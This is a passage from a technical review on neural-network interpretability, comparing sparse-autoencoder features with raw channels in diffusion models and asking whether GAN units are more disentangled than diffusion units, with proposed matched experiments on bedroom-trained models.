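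The measure is odd because class numbers are arbitrary. A feature whose ten photographs are split evenly between classes 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5, while an equally pure feature split evenly between classes 1 and 37 has a standard deviation of 18. Ten photographs drawn at random from 37 equally common breeds would give about 10 on average, so even the best layer is only a little purer than chance on the pet photographs. The bottleneck's 9.35 on Caltech-101 is much further below chance, since random choice among 101 equally common classes would give nearly 30.

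Some individual features are still quite pure. For two of those shown, eight of nine photographs were of the same breed. But *Revelio* compares layers, noise levels and models, not sparse features with raw channels, so it doesn't show that the features are purer than the channels they came from.

### Why clean features don't imply clean channels

SAE features are clean partly because SAE training rewards reconstructions that use few features, an objective that was not used to train the network's own channels. Surkov and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, since the sparse features were more specific than the neurons in all four blocks.

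As with linear probes and attention maps, rotating the channels doesn't change the result. If a rotation matrix R turns every activation vector x into Rx, an SAE with encoder W_enc Rᵀ, decoder R W_dec and bias Rb produces the same z at every location and the same reconstruction error, so the feature maps and labels stay the same too. A good set of sparse features can therefore exist whether each channel follows one object or no channel follows any. To learn about the channels from a dictionary, a researcher would have to check whether each direction f_i is concentrated on a few channels or spread over hundreds.

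The dictionary is also an incomplete description of the layer. Tinaz and colleagues' reconstructions explained between 36% and 78% of the variance in the updates, depending on the block, the step and k. For SDXL Turbo with k = 10, the range was 59% to 74%. The unexplained variance may be noise, but it may also contain concepts for which the dictionary has no feature, so the absence of a "lamp" feature doesn't show that the layer doesn't represent lamps. When editing images, both groups added feature directions to the original activations, or subtracted them, so that reconstruction error would not also alter the picture.

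Raising k reduces the error but allows more active features at each location. Surkov and colleagues used k = 160 for RIEBench. That is a small share of the 5,120 features, but 160 features describe a location much less compactly than ten do.

### Whether the same features would appear again

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a common test for this, which matches each feature in one SAE to the most similar direction in a second SAE trained with another random seed, then averages the cosine similarities. By this measure, standard SAEs often learn quite different dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs had seemed more stable, but *Aligned Training* attributes this to runs sharing the same starting weights.

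Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that fail to reappear individually still lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear, so the disagreement is not just noise. In an image model, for instance, one SAE might divide a subspace for grassy areas into "lawn" and "pasture" while another divides it into "near grass" and "distant grass". Both would reconstruct the layer well, and neither division would be the correct one. The unstable features also had little individual effect on the network's output.

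Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for language models on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

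These results make it risky to draw conclusions from the number of named features, because it depends on the dictionary's size, k, the amount of data and possibly the seed, as well as on the diffusion model. The studies of Stable Diffusion and SDXL Turbo compare different SAE settings, but they don't report how many labelled features reappear when training is repeated. Testing this would take little compute, since Tinaz and colleagues trained an SAE on a 16 × 16 layer in about an hour on one graphics processor.

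The names also depend on the tools that produce them. If the tagger doesn't recognise headboards, no feature can receive that label, and a poor outline can push a good feature below the threshold. Using a vision-language model to describe features avoids the fixed list of classes but has other problems. Surkov and colleagues found GPT-4o's captions unsatisfactory for every block except the one in the encoder, because the other blocks' features had subtler effects.

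### Diffusion transformers

Recent work has moved to diffusion transformers, where SAEs are harder to train. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter transformer. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, because most of the variance in the activations lay in a few dozen dimensions and the SAE concentrated on those. Rescaling the activations so that all dimensions had equal variance reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

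An SAE can have this problem even when it explains almost all the variance. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were active in a sample of 256,000 activation vectors. Subtracting the average activation before training generally made more features usable.

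The researchers then tested whether changing one feature is enough to change an attribute, such as turning a dress red. They represented each feature by the 64 image patches that activated it most and used an image-text model, SigLIP 2, to find the feature whose patches best matched a description. They added that feature's direction only inside a mask of the object. Across 1,000 cases, the best dictionaries achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement that a reference method did by using the full difference between the activations for the original and target images.

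That is a strong result for a single direction, but the researchers chose the edit strength that gave the highest score in each case, and SigLIP 2 both selected the feature and scored the outcome. Edits that matched the description better also didn't reliably leave the rest of the picture intact. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the label describes what activates a feature, while the edit depends on what the feature's direction adds to the network. This applies to any labelled feature, so one with excellent masks for dresses could still be poor at changing them.

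Another limit on editing appeared in FLUX.1, where a feature for anime style affected an image generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not one generated from "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suspect that features in later layers have little effect unless earlier layers have already prepared a suitable image.

Other recent work addresses how activations change during denoising. Tinaz and colleagues use separate dictionaries, which makes it difficult to follow one feature from step to step. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead learns a single dictionary for several U-Net blocks and all denoising steps. It also describes TIDE, which gives the SAE information about the timestep, and SAEmnesia, which uses concept labels during training to concentrate each target concept in fewer features. This may help remove a concept from a model, but it makes clean features even weaker evidence about the model's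 own organisation, because the training is designed to produce them. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) is another attempt to adapt SAEs to denoising over time.

SAEs also describe activations rather than the computation that produces them. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces connections between features, notes that a link between sparse features on either side of an MLP passes through the MLP's nonlinear function, so researchers have to estimate the link separately for each input.

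The most relevant result for single units comes from Shabalin and colleagues, who compared 64,000 sparse features in FLUX.1 with hidden MLP neurons. They gave a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, images with the active areas painted blue and had it describe what each feature or neuron responded to. The model then judged whether other images fitted the description. Sparse features scored higher overall, but several neurons had exceptionally high scores. The researchers found that these neurons' maps covered connected areas with a fixed meaning.

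The scores are a rough guide, as the researchers warn that their method may reward simple properties such as colour. They also tested a dictionary made from stored activation vectors instead of trained directions. It scored about as well as the SAE, but its features mostly followed colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's more often followed objects such as hats and faces and covered them more completely. Comparing the features with segmentation masks would have revealed this difference. Masks could also show how many of FLUX.1's neurons outline an object as well as the best few seem to.

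## Judging whether diffusion units are more or less disentangled than GAN units

Researchers have described diffusion models as disentangled, and also as better than GANs at representing images. Neither description has to be about single channels, because "disentangled" can refer to different properties of an image generator:

- Clean edits: changing one attribute of a picture, such as a person's smile, leaves the rest as it was.
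- Readable features: a simple classifier can predict labels from all of a layer's activations together.
- Clean units: each channel follows a single concept.

A model can allow clean edits and have readable features even if none of its units is clean.

### Clean edits

GANs have a reputation for disentanglement largely because researchers found directions in their input space that changed one attribute of the picture and little else. *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 allows such edits without retraining. An edit had to change only the target attribute, and the settings learned on one image also had to work on similar images.

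Their sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the text embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt) determine the picture. With the same starting noise, replacing the embedding of "a photo of person" with that of "a photo of person with smile" at every step produced a smiling picture of a different person. Making the replacement only after the first 30% of the denoising kept the person the same and added the smile.

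The researchers then replaced the sudden switch with a mixture,

c_t = λ_t c¹ + (1 − λ_t) c⁰

and optimised one weight λ_t for each of the 50 steps. One term of the loss rewarded changes that fitted the new description, as measured by CLIP, and another penalised changes to the picture's content. Nothing else was trainable.

This worked well for attributes of the whole picture, such as drawing styles, building materials and weather, and for facial expressions. It failed for small additions, such as earrings on a person or toppings on a cake, which tended to change the person's identity or the cake's style as well. Eleven raters compared the method with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes a diffusion model for each edit. They mostly preferred the new method for six of eight attributes, but not for turning faces into sketches or Pixar characters.

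The raters saw no GAN edits, so the study doesn't rank the two families even on editing. It also reveals little about how disentangled their units are. The text embedding feeds every cross-attention layer, so changing it can alter thousands of channels at once, and a smile in the edited picture looks the same whether it depends on one channel or all of them. The failed edits reveal just as little, because Stable Diffusion could have a channel that controls only earrings, even if changing the prompt can't isolate it.

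*Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) describes a comparison of GANs and diffusion models. Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma found that similarities between colours in StyleGAN's latent space mirror those people perceive, while similarities in diffusion models' latent spaces do not. This result concerns how colours are arranged in a latent space, not what single channels do.

### Readable features

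*Do Text-free Diffusion Models Learn Discriminative Visual Representations?* (Mukhopadhyay, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2023) ranked diffusion models above GANs. It used a U-Net trained on images without captions or class labels, taken from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), whose title refers to the quality of generated images.

The researchers added noise to ImageNet photographs, ran the U-Net once on each, and averaged the activations of one block down to a 2 × 2 grid. They trained a linear classifier on these averages to choose among 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, the best results came from timesteps 90 and 150 and from block 24 of 37, a little after the bottleneck at block 19. The bottleneck worked better for telling bird species apart.

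The linear classifier was right for 64.9% of the photographs, compared with a published figure of 60.8% for BigBiGAN, a GAN trained together with an encoder. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues concluded that diffusion models beat GANs at image classification.

BigBiGAN's figure comes from its encoder's features, so it doesn't describe the generator's units. The 4.1-point lead is also small compared with the effect of changing the classifier. Replacing the linear layer with a small transformer on the same frozen U-Net raised the score from 64.9% to 74.6%.

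Even a perfectly fair comparison of this kind would not show whether diffusion units are more or less disentangled than GAN units, because the classifiers combine many channels. The same is true of Baranchuk and colleagues' comparison of segmenters.

### Two ways for units to be clean

The DCI scores from disentanglement research make the claim about single units more precise. "Disentanglement" in this narrow sense is the degree to which each unit captures at most one attribute. "Completeness" is the degree to which each attribute depends on at most one unit. "Informativeness" is how accurately all the units together predict the attributes.

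*InfoDiffusion* (2023) gives the calculation for disentanglement. A model learns to predict each attribute and reports how important each unit is for the prediction. If p_i lists the relative importance of unit i for the different attributes, its score is

D_i = 1 − H(p_i)

where H is the entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1. A unit that matters only for beds scores 1, and one that matters equally for beds, windows and lamps scores 0. With importances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is about 0.42.

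Disentanglement and completeness can differ a lot. One living-room GAN had 65 sofa units in a single layer. If each responded only to sofas, all 65 would be perfectly disentangled, but the representation of sofas would be far from complete.

The published DCI scores don't compare the channels of the two families either. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) calculated them for StyleGAN2's latent spaces, including one with a separate style parameter for each channel. That is close to a test of units, but each parameter is a single number for the whole image, not a spatial map. *InfoDiffusion* scored a latent vector added to a diffusion model, not the channels of its U-Net.

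### The case that GAN units are cleaner

Researchers have counted many GAN units that match objects and shown that switching off sets of these units removes the objects. Researchers studying diffusion models have instead turned to learned dictionaries, often on the grounds that single neurons are polysemantic. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), for example, presents polysemantic neurons as a basic obstacle for methods such as ConceptPrune and uses SAEs to erase concepts.

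Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, directly compared channels with sparse features in one decoder layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They started from a picture generated with one channel turned up, then adjusted the latent by gradient ascent to activate that channel as strongly as possible. They did the same for the sparse features.

Most pictures for raw channels showed no recognisable object. Channel 25 produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and fur, and the dataset images that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears. Channel 1214 produced butterfly shapes at timestep 1 but mostly noise at timesteps 181 and 401. Many sparse features gave clearer results, including one for human figures and another for diagonal compositions.

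This is some evidence that many diffusion channels are hard to interpret, but the researchers judged the pictures by eye and didn't count how many channels were clear. Channel 25 might also be less mixed than it looks. If it is active on animals of every species, it could match masks for "animal" well in a test. The optimised pictures activated it at 14.3, well above its normal range of 3 to 5, so they may not show what it usually responds to.

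A more basic problem with using such results against diffusion models is that they compare two ways of describing a diffusion model, not a diffusion model with a GAN. The same is true of RIEBench and of Shabalin and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1, where sparse features also did better than neurons. An SAE trained on a GAN layer would probably give cleaner features than the GAN's channels too. The preference for dictionaries may also partly reflect timing, because *GAN Dissection* appeared in 2018, years before researchers applied SAEs to diffusion models.

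### The case that no difference is known

Bed or sofa channels may be unreported in diffusion U-Nets only because no one has systematically surveyed the channels. The GAN counts depend on a lenient cutoff and have no rotated baseline. The same procedure might yield just as many matches in a diffusion model.

A lenient cutoff can still allow a useful comparison if both networks go through the same procedure. Zhou and colleagues report that changing the IoU cutoff changed the number of matched units in every classifier they tested, but not the ranking of the networks. Here, however, the diffusion model and the GAN have not gone through the same procedure.

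So the evidence better supports the claim that no difference is known. The census shows that some GAN channels follow objects, but there is no comparable evidence that diffusion channels don't. The few exceptionally interpretable neurons in FLUX.1 suggest that diffusion models have some clean units too. It is unknown how common such units are in either family when both are judged by the same standard.

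### Why the published numbers don't compare

It is tempting to compare the object units that Bau and colleagues counted in GANs with the labelled features in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, because both studies used masks and IoU. Almost everything else differs:

| | GAN units | Diffusion features |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers scored | 512 channels of one layer | 5,120 learned features per SAE |
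| Pictures | One kind of scene per GAN | Varied pictures from 40,000 web captions |
| Source of masks | One segmentation network with a fixed list of classes | An image tagger, an object detector and Segment Anything |
| Cutoff for the map | Fitted to each unit and concept | 0.1 after rescaling to 0–1 |
| IoU needed for a label | 0.05 over 1,000 pictures | 0.5, apparently in a single picture |

The threshold of 0.5 can let in a feature with a single good match, but it can also exclude good units. Suppose a unit is active only on sofas and reaches an IoU of 0.4 in every picture with a sofa. It would easily pass the GAN test but never get a label in the diffusion study.

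The choice of segmenter can also change the scores considerably. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) used masks from several segmentation models to explain neurons in an image classifier. In one set of results for the same classifier, the average IoU ranged from 0.19 to 0.27 depending on the segmentation model.

The range of pictures matters even more. If windows cover a tenth of the pixels, as they might in bedroom pictures, a mask that covers a random tenth can just reach the GAN cutoff of 0.05. If windows cover only 0.5% of the pixels, as they might in a varied collection of web images, such a mask scores about 0.005. The cutoff is much harder to reach by accident on varied images, but it is also harder to reach for a unit that does respond to windows, because many more other things might activate it. A bedroom generator also has 512 channels for a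 few dozen common objects and parts, while Stable Diffusion has to represent thousands.

### A test on matched models

Most of these differences would disappear if both models were trained on the same pictures. LSUN bedrooms, a large collection of bedroom photographs, is the obvious choice because Bau and colleagues dissected a Progressive GAN trained on it, and Baranchuk and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on it without labels or prompts.

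The layers need to match as well. The GAN's object units are most common in layers 4 to 7, and layer 7 has a 32 × 32 grid, as does the middle of the diffusion decoder. But the GAN layer has 256 channels and the U-Net layer has 512. A wider layer has more chances to contain a good unit, so the fairest solution is to train a narrower U-Net. An alternative that takes less compute is to draw 256 of the 512 channels at random, several times, and average the results.

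The test could then run as follows:

1. Generate several thousand bedrooms with the GAN, save the layer's activations, and label the pictures with one segmentation network and one list of concepts.
2. Add noise to the same pictures, run the diffusion U-Net on them, and save its activations at a few low timesteps.
3. On half of the pictures, train a linear probe for each concept, and find the single unit and cutoff that match the concept best.
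4. On the other half, measure the IoU of the probe and of the chosen unit.
5. Rotate the channels of each layer at random and repeat steps 3 and 4, about ten times.

With this set-up, both models' activations correspond to the same pictures and are compared with the same masks. Testing each diffusion unit at several timesteps would give it extra chances to match a concept, so the researchers should pick one timestep for the whole layer, based on the probe's score.

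GAN pictures have flaws that were absent from the diffusion model's training data, which could put the diffusion model at a disadvantage. Repeating its half of the test on bedrooms it generated would show how much this matters. The comparison also needs hand labels for a few hundred of the pictures, to check whether the segmentation network makes more mistakes on one model's pictures than the other's. It should include several training runs of each model, because the three versions of the bedroom GAN that Bau and colleagues compared differed considerably in their number of matched units.

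Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018) shows one way to compare the probe with the best unit. For hundreds of concepts, they used training images to choose the best single channel of an image classifier and to learn a weighted combination of all the layer's channels, then compared the two on held-out images. The combination did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours.

They also kept only the channels with the largest weights and retrained the combination. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 channels, segmentation was best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Doing the same with the two bedroom models would show how many channels each needs to segment a bed or a lamp, which is a measure of completeness.

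### Which result would support which answer

The most useful number for each concept is the best unit's IoU divided by the probe's IoU. This ratio measures how much of the linearly readable information a single channel carries, and it largely cancels out differences in how well the two layers represent the concept. The rotated channels give the score the best unit would get if the axes had no special meaning.

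The IoUs below are invented to show how to read the test. Each cell lists the IoUs for the probe, the best unit and the best rotated unit.

| GAN | Diffusion model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.17 / 0.15 | GAN units are cleaner |
| 0.70 / 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.15 | Diffusion units are cleaner |
| 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.44 / 0.16 | Both have clean units, with no clear difference |
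| 0.70 / 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.18 / 0.16 | Neither model's channels are special |
| 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.19 / 0.07 | The diffusion layer is less readable, but its units are about as clean |

In the last row, the best GAN unit scores more than twice as high as the best diffusion unit, but each reaches about 64% of its probe's score. Without the probes, the difference in unit scores would look like strong evidence that GAN units are more disentangled.

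Rotation could plausibly make no difference. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* repeated the rotation experiment on three image classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell as the channels rotated. In a version with no activation function on its residual blocks' outputs, the number started much lower and did not fall. In ConvNeXt, which also lacks that activation function, it rose. The residual blocks of a diffusion U-Net also end without an activation function, so the test should cover both their raw outputs and the activations just after the next activation function. Otherwise a poor result might only reflect where the researchers measured.

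Before concluding that one family has cleaner units, researchers should find a difference that appears for most concepts and is larger than the variation between training runs. They would also need to check where each unit is active outside the concept's mask, because a unit with a low IoU for beds might respond only to pillows, which would make it clean but narrow, or to both beds and curtains.

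Even a clear result would apply only to bedrooms and these two architectures. Stable Diffusion's units could be much more polysemantic than those of a bedroom diffusion model, because it has far more concepts to fit into its channels.

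## What could make GAN units and diffusion units differ

The matched test on bedroom models would show whether the units of the two families differ, but not why. A Progressive GAN and Stable Diffusion differ in at least five ways that could explain a difference between their units: how their layers treat the channel axes, how many concepts share the channels, how information about the picture reaches a layer, how many noise levels one network handles, and whether it takes a text prompt. All five explanations are hypotheses, since nobody has measured the difference they would explain. Experiments support some parts of them, mostly in toy networks, image classifiers and StyleGAN2.

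### Axes that the architecture favours

Concepts have a reason to line up with channels only if something in the network treats the channels differently from other directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* works out how much freedom each activation function leaves. Let σ be a function that acts on each channel separately, and let A be an invertible matrix that mixes the channels beforehand. Later layers can undo the mixing if some matrix B satisfies

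σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

Without an activation function, any A works. With ReLU, A can only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number, which doesn't change what any channel represents. The same restriction applies to leaky ReLU, which Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2 use.

For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

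The researchers checked this on a small image classifier. They transformed the channels of one layer just before its activation function, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Reordering and rescaling the channels reduced accuracy much less than rotating them at random.

Scaling each channel separately could have a similar effect. If a layer can scale each channel differently for each picture, it can adjust a concept confined to one channel with a single change, while a concept spread over 50 channels requires 50 coordinated changes. A residual sum doesn't favor single-channel concepts in this way, because applying the same rotation to both terms just rotates the result.

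StyleGAN2 is the best case for this explanation. It converts the random vector z into an intermediate vector w, and a learned linear function at each layer converts w into style parameters, one per channel. Each parameter scales one channel's whole map. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Zongze Wu, Dani Lischinski and Eli Shechtman measured where each parameter affects the picture:

1. Generate a picture and compute the gradient of its pixels with respect to one style parameter. This gives a map of where a small change to the parameter would alter the picture.
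2. Compare the map with masks from a segmentation network, and record which region it overlaps most.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 style codes (complete sets of style parameters). A channel counts as locally active if it keeps matching the same region.

| Generator | Channels | Locally active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

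They also looked for single channels that control a particular attribute, and found them for 16 of 26 attributes. The style parameters were more disentangled than z or w, according to the DCI scores. One reason is that each entry of w feeds into the style parameters of every layer, so changing one entry alters many channels.

This is good evidence that single GAN channels can have local effects, because the gradients measure an effect on the picture, while matching a unit's map to a mask does not. But the study has no rotated baseline, so it doesn't show that per-channel scaling is the cause. The high share for faces may also come partly from the photographs, which are aligned so that the mouth is always in about the same place. A channel that affects only the lower middle of the picture would match the mouth every time. Since all three generators have the same basic architecture, something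 other than the axes must account for the fourfold difference between faces and bedrooms.

Diffusion U-Nets also have operations that act on each channel separately. Their residual blocks apply the activation function SiLU, and the U-Net of Dhariwal and Nichol also scales each channel. Without labels, though, the scale depends only on the timestep. It is the same for every bedroom image at a given noise level, so it can't strengthen a curtain channel in one image and weaken it in another. This might make diffusion units match objects less cleanly than StyleGAN2's. It would not explain a difference from Progressive GAN, which has no style parameters and still has many units that match objects.

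The most direct support for this explanation comes from the ResNet-50 without a ReLU after its residual sums, where rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units. The analogy with a diffusion U-Net is imperfect, because the next block of that ResNet begins with a convolution, which can undo a rotation, while the next block of the U-Net begins with normalisation and SiLU, which can't. ConvNeXt also shows that an architecture can favour certain axes without those axes being meaningful. Its blocks begin by filtering each channel separately, so its axes aren't arbitrary either, yet rotation increased the number of interpretable units.

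The training algorithm can also favour axes. Adam, a common optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its path depends on the axes in which the weights are written. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested this on a small matrix problem. Rotating the starting point left gradient descent's solution unchanged but changed Adam's by about a third of its size. In language models, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) linked optimisers of this kind to a few channels with extreme values. A version of Adam that works on rotated gradients effectively removed them. The researchers suspect that these channels carry no meaningful information about the input, which would make them another case of favoured axes that don't represent concepts.

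To test this explanation on its own, researchers could train each bedroom model with and without an extra learned matrix that mixes the channels next to the dissected layer. If the layer has only linear operations on both sides, its choice of axes is arbitrary, but the network can still compute everything it could before. If the explanation is right, the best unit would then do no better than a rotated unit in both the GAN and the diffusion model, while the linear probe's score would stay about the same.

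### How many concepts share the channels

A model trained on web images has far more concepts to represent than a GAN trained on bedroom images, so more of its channels may each have to represent several concepts.

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in toy networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. For a network without activation functions, the loss behaves like

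L ≈ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where W_i is the direction that stores feature i and I_i is the feature's importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the interference between features whose directions overlap. In such a network it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. With an activation function it can, if the features are rare enough, because the function filters out some of the interference.

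They also trained networks with ten features and five hidden neurons, each neuron having its own ReLU. Each feature was a quarter less important than the one before. The result depended on how often the features were active:

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons encode |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | One feature each |
| 20–50% | Three neurons have one feature each, and two neurons share three features |
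| 5–8% | All five neurons are polysemantic and together encode eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature has its own pair of neurons |

Five neurons can form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row all ten features fit, but no neuron belongs to one feature alone.

The rarity of features mattered more than their number. In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, adding more features made little difference, because there were already far more features than dimensions. So for image generators, the important change may be that beds appear in almost every bedroom picture but in very few pictures from the web.

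Which concepts share a channel may depend on which occur together. In the toy networks, features that always appeared together tended to get separate directions, while features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions along the same line. A model trained on bedrooms would then put beds and lamps on separate channels, but a model trained on web-scale data could put lighthouses and circuit boards on the same one. This is less certain for images than for toy data, because a layer has a separate activation vector at each location, and a bed and a lamp rarely occupy the same location even when they are in the same room.

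The StyleGAN2 counts fit the idea loosely, since bedrooms vary more than aligned faces and the bedroom model had a smaller share of locally active channels. But a 2020 study by Bau and colleagues is a strong counterexample. They used the same segmentation network and cutoffs to dissect a VGG-16 classifier for 365 kinds of scene and a GAN that generates only kitchens. Among the 512 units in the classifier's last convolutional layer, they found units for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In the GAN layer with the most matches, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts, one matched a material and six matched colours.

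A network with many concepts can therefore still have object units. The scene classifier may have them partly because objects are useful for recognising scenes. Its most interpretable units were those that mattered for many of the 365 scene classes, so its task may favour clean object units in a way that denoising does not.

Polysemantic units may also have causes other than lack of room. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found them in small networks with fewer features than neurons. It suggests that training is more likely to end in an overlapping arrangement because there are many more ways to assign features to overlapping groups of neurons than to separate neurons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a similar result by Lecomte and colleagues, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that regularisation or noise in the neurons can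 also produce polysemantic units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition as a hypothesis even for large language models, where the idea has had the most attention.

An experiment could test whether crowding is the cause by varying only the number of concepts. Researchers would train the same U-Net on bedrooms alone, on ten scene types including bedrooms, and on a hundred, then dissect all three models on the same bedroom pictures. If crowding is the cause, the best unit's IoU should fall relative to the probe's as the number of scene types grows, and recover in a wider network. Minor objects such as lamps should lose their units before beds do, since theory by Scherlis and colleagues suggests that less important features are the first to share. Repeating the experiment with GANs would show whether their units are affected as much.

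### How information reaches a layer

A convolutional GAN generator has to build the whole layout from z. Everything in the finished picture passes through every layer, so a middle layer has to specify a window on the left before later layers can draw it. A U-Net receives a noisy picture that may already show the window, and its skip connections can carry the window's edges from the encoder straight to the decoder. The U-Net may therefore have less need for a channel that represents "window" in the activations researchers examine.

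The layers where object units occur offer some indirect support. In the kitchen GAN, the number of distinct objects and parts with matching units peaked at layer 5 of 15, whereas in the VGG-16 classifier object classes were most numerous at the last convolutional layer. Both results fit the idea that object units are most common in layers far from the pixels but after the network has computed the layout. It is less obvious where such layers would be in a U-Net with skip connections.

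However, the explanation works much better at low noise than at high noise. Near the start of generation, the input shows almost nothing, and the U-Net has to determine the layout much as a GAN does. Linear probes and sparse features do reveal the layout at this stage. At low noise, Baranchuk and colleagues' best features came from the middle of the decoder, so it still carries information about objects despite the skip connections. A shorter route for fine detail might reduce the number of channels needed for objects, but it doesn't obviously make those channels less selective. It could even make them more selective, since they would no longer have to carry detail.

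No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. One could train bedroom U-Nets with their skip connections removed one level at a time, and dissect the same decoder layer in each. Removing the connections will probably make the model worse at denoising, so the best unit's score should again be measured relative to the probe's. Training the same U-Net against a discriminator, with the same noisy input, would separate the effect of the information path from the effect of adversarial training. If its units still looked like those of an ordinary diffusion model, adversarial training could not explain why GAN units are clean.

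### One network for all noise levels

A GAN layer has the same function every time it runs, whereas a diffusion layer has to help place a bed at high noise and sharpen the bedspread at low noise. A diffusion channel might therefore respond to beds at one noise level and to fabric at another.

The evidence so far is mostly against large changes of this kind. In the middle block of Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Net, the pattern across channels barely depended on the noise. The sparse features from SDXL Turbo also carried over to SDXL's many-step generation, although the one-step model is derived from SDXL and may have inherited its directions. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's butterfly channel is a possible counterexample, because it was clear only at low noise.

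A diffusion unit whose role changes with the noise level would not look polysemantic when researchers dissect each level separately, unless sharing weights across levels forces a compromise at every level. To test whether sharing has this effect, researchers could train one U-Net on all noise levels and another only on timesteps around 100, then dissect both at timestep 100.

### Text prompts

The prompt could spread each object over many channels, because the vector that cross-attention adds to a location for the word "bed" need not point along a single channel. Training on captions might instead lead the network to represent objects separately, because captions show which things people name.

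ConceptPrune shows that some hidden neurons are more active when the prompt names a certain object, but not whether training on text made those neurons more or less selective. Training two U-Nets on the same pictures, one with captions and one with every caption left blank, could test this. Dissecting both with an empty prompt would separate the lasting effect of text training on the units from the immediate effect of a word in the prompt. It would also be useful to dissect a GAN trained on captions, because its units should change in the same direction if the text explanation is correct.

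### Predictions for other diffusion models

The explanations make different predictions for a diffusion model trained on one kind of scene without prompts, and for a diffusion transformer in place of a U-Net:

| Explanation | Diffusion U-Net for one scene type | Effect of switching to a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured axes | Still applies | Block outputs become less clean, hidden MLP neurons do not |
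| Number of concepts | Mostly stops applying | No change if the width and the training pictures are the same |
| Path of information | Still applies | May weaken, as many designs have no long skip connections |
| Many noise levels | Still applies | No change |
| Text prompts | Stops applying | Depends on how text enters the network |

The bedroom test can narrow down the causes. If the bedroom diffusion model has clean units and Stable Diffusion does not, the most likely causes are the number of concepts and the text conditioning. If even the bedroom model's units are worse than the GAN's, neither can be the whole cause.

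For transformers, the prediction about axes is less simple than it first appears. Their blocks communicate by residual sums and attention, which would leave the axes free, but many of them also scale every channel:

z_{k+1} = z_k + α_k · A_k(z_k)

Here z_k is the input to block k, A_k(z_k) is what the block computes, and α_k contains one multiplier per channel. A small network called AdaLN-zero sets these multipliers from the timestep and the prompt.

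*Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that a few channels in diffusion transformers have values over 100 times larger than typical ones. These are channel 676 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and channels 154 and 1446 in FLUX. The Stable Diffusion 2.1 U-Net has nothing similar. The transformers' large-valued channels coincide with the largest multipliers in α_k, so the transformers have favoured axes.

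The largest channel is a poor candidate for an object unit, though, because it is nearly constant across the picture and so carries little information about where anything is. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 its value averages −44.5 and varies by only about 0.5, while the tenth-largest channel averages −0.2 and varies by about 2.4. When Gan and colleagues shrank such large channels with the model's own normalisation, the boundaries between object parts became clearer in the features. A census of a transformer should apply the same normalisation, or at least report these channels separately.

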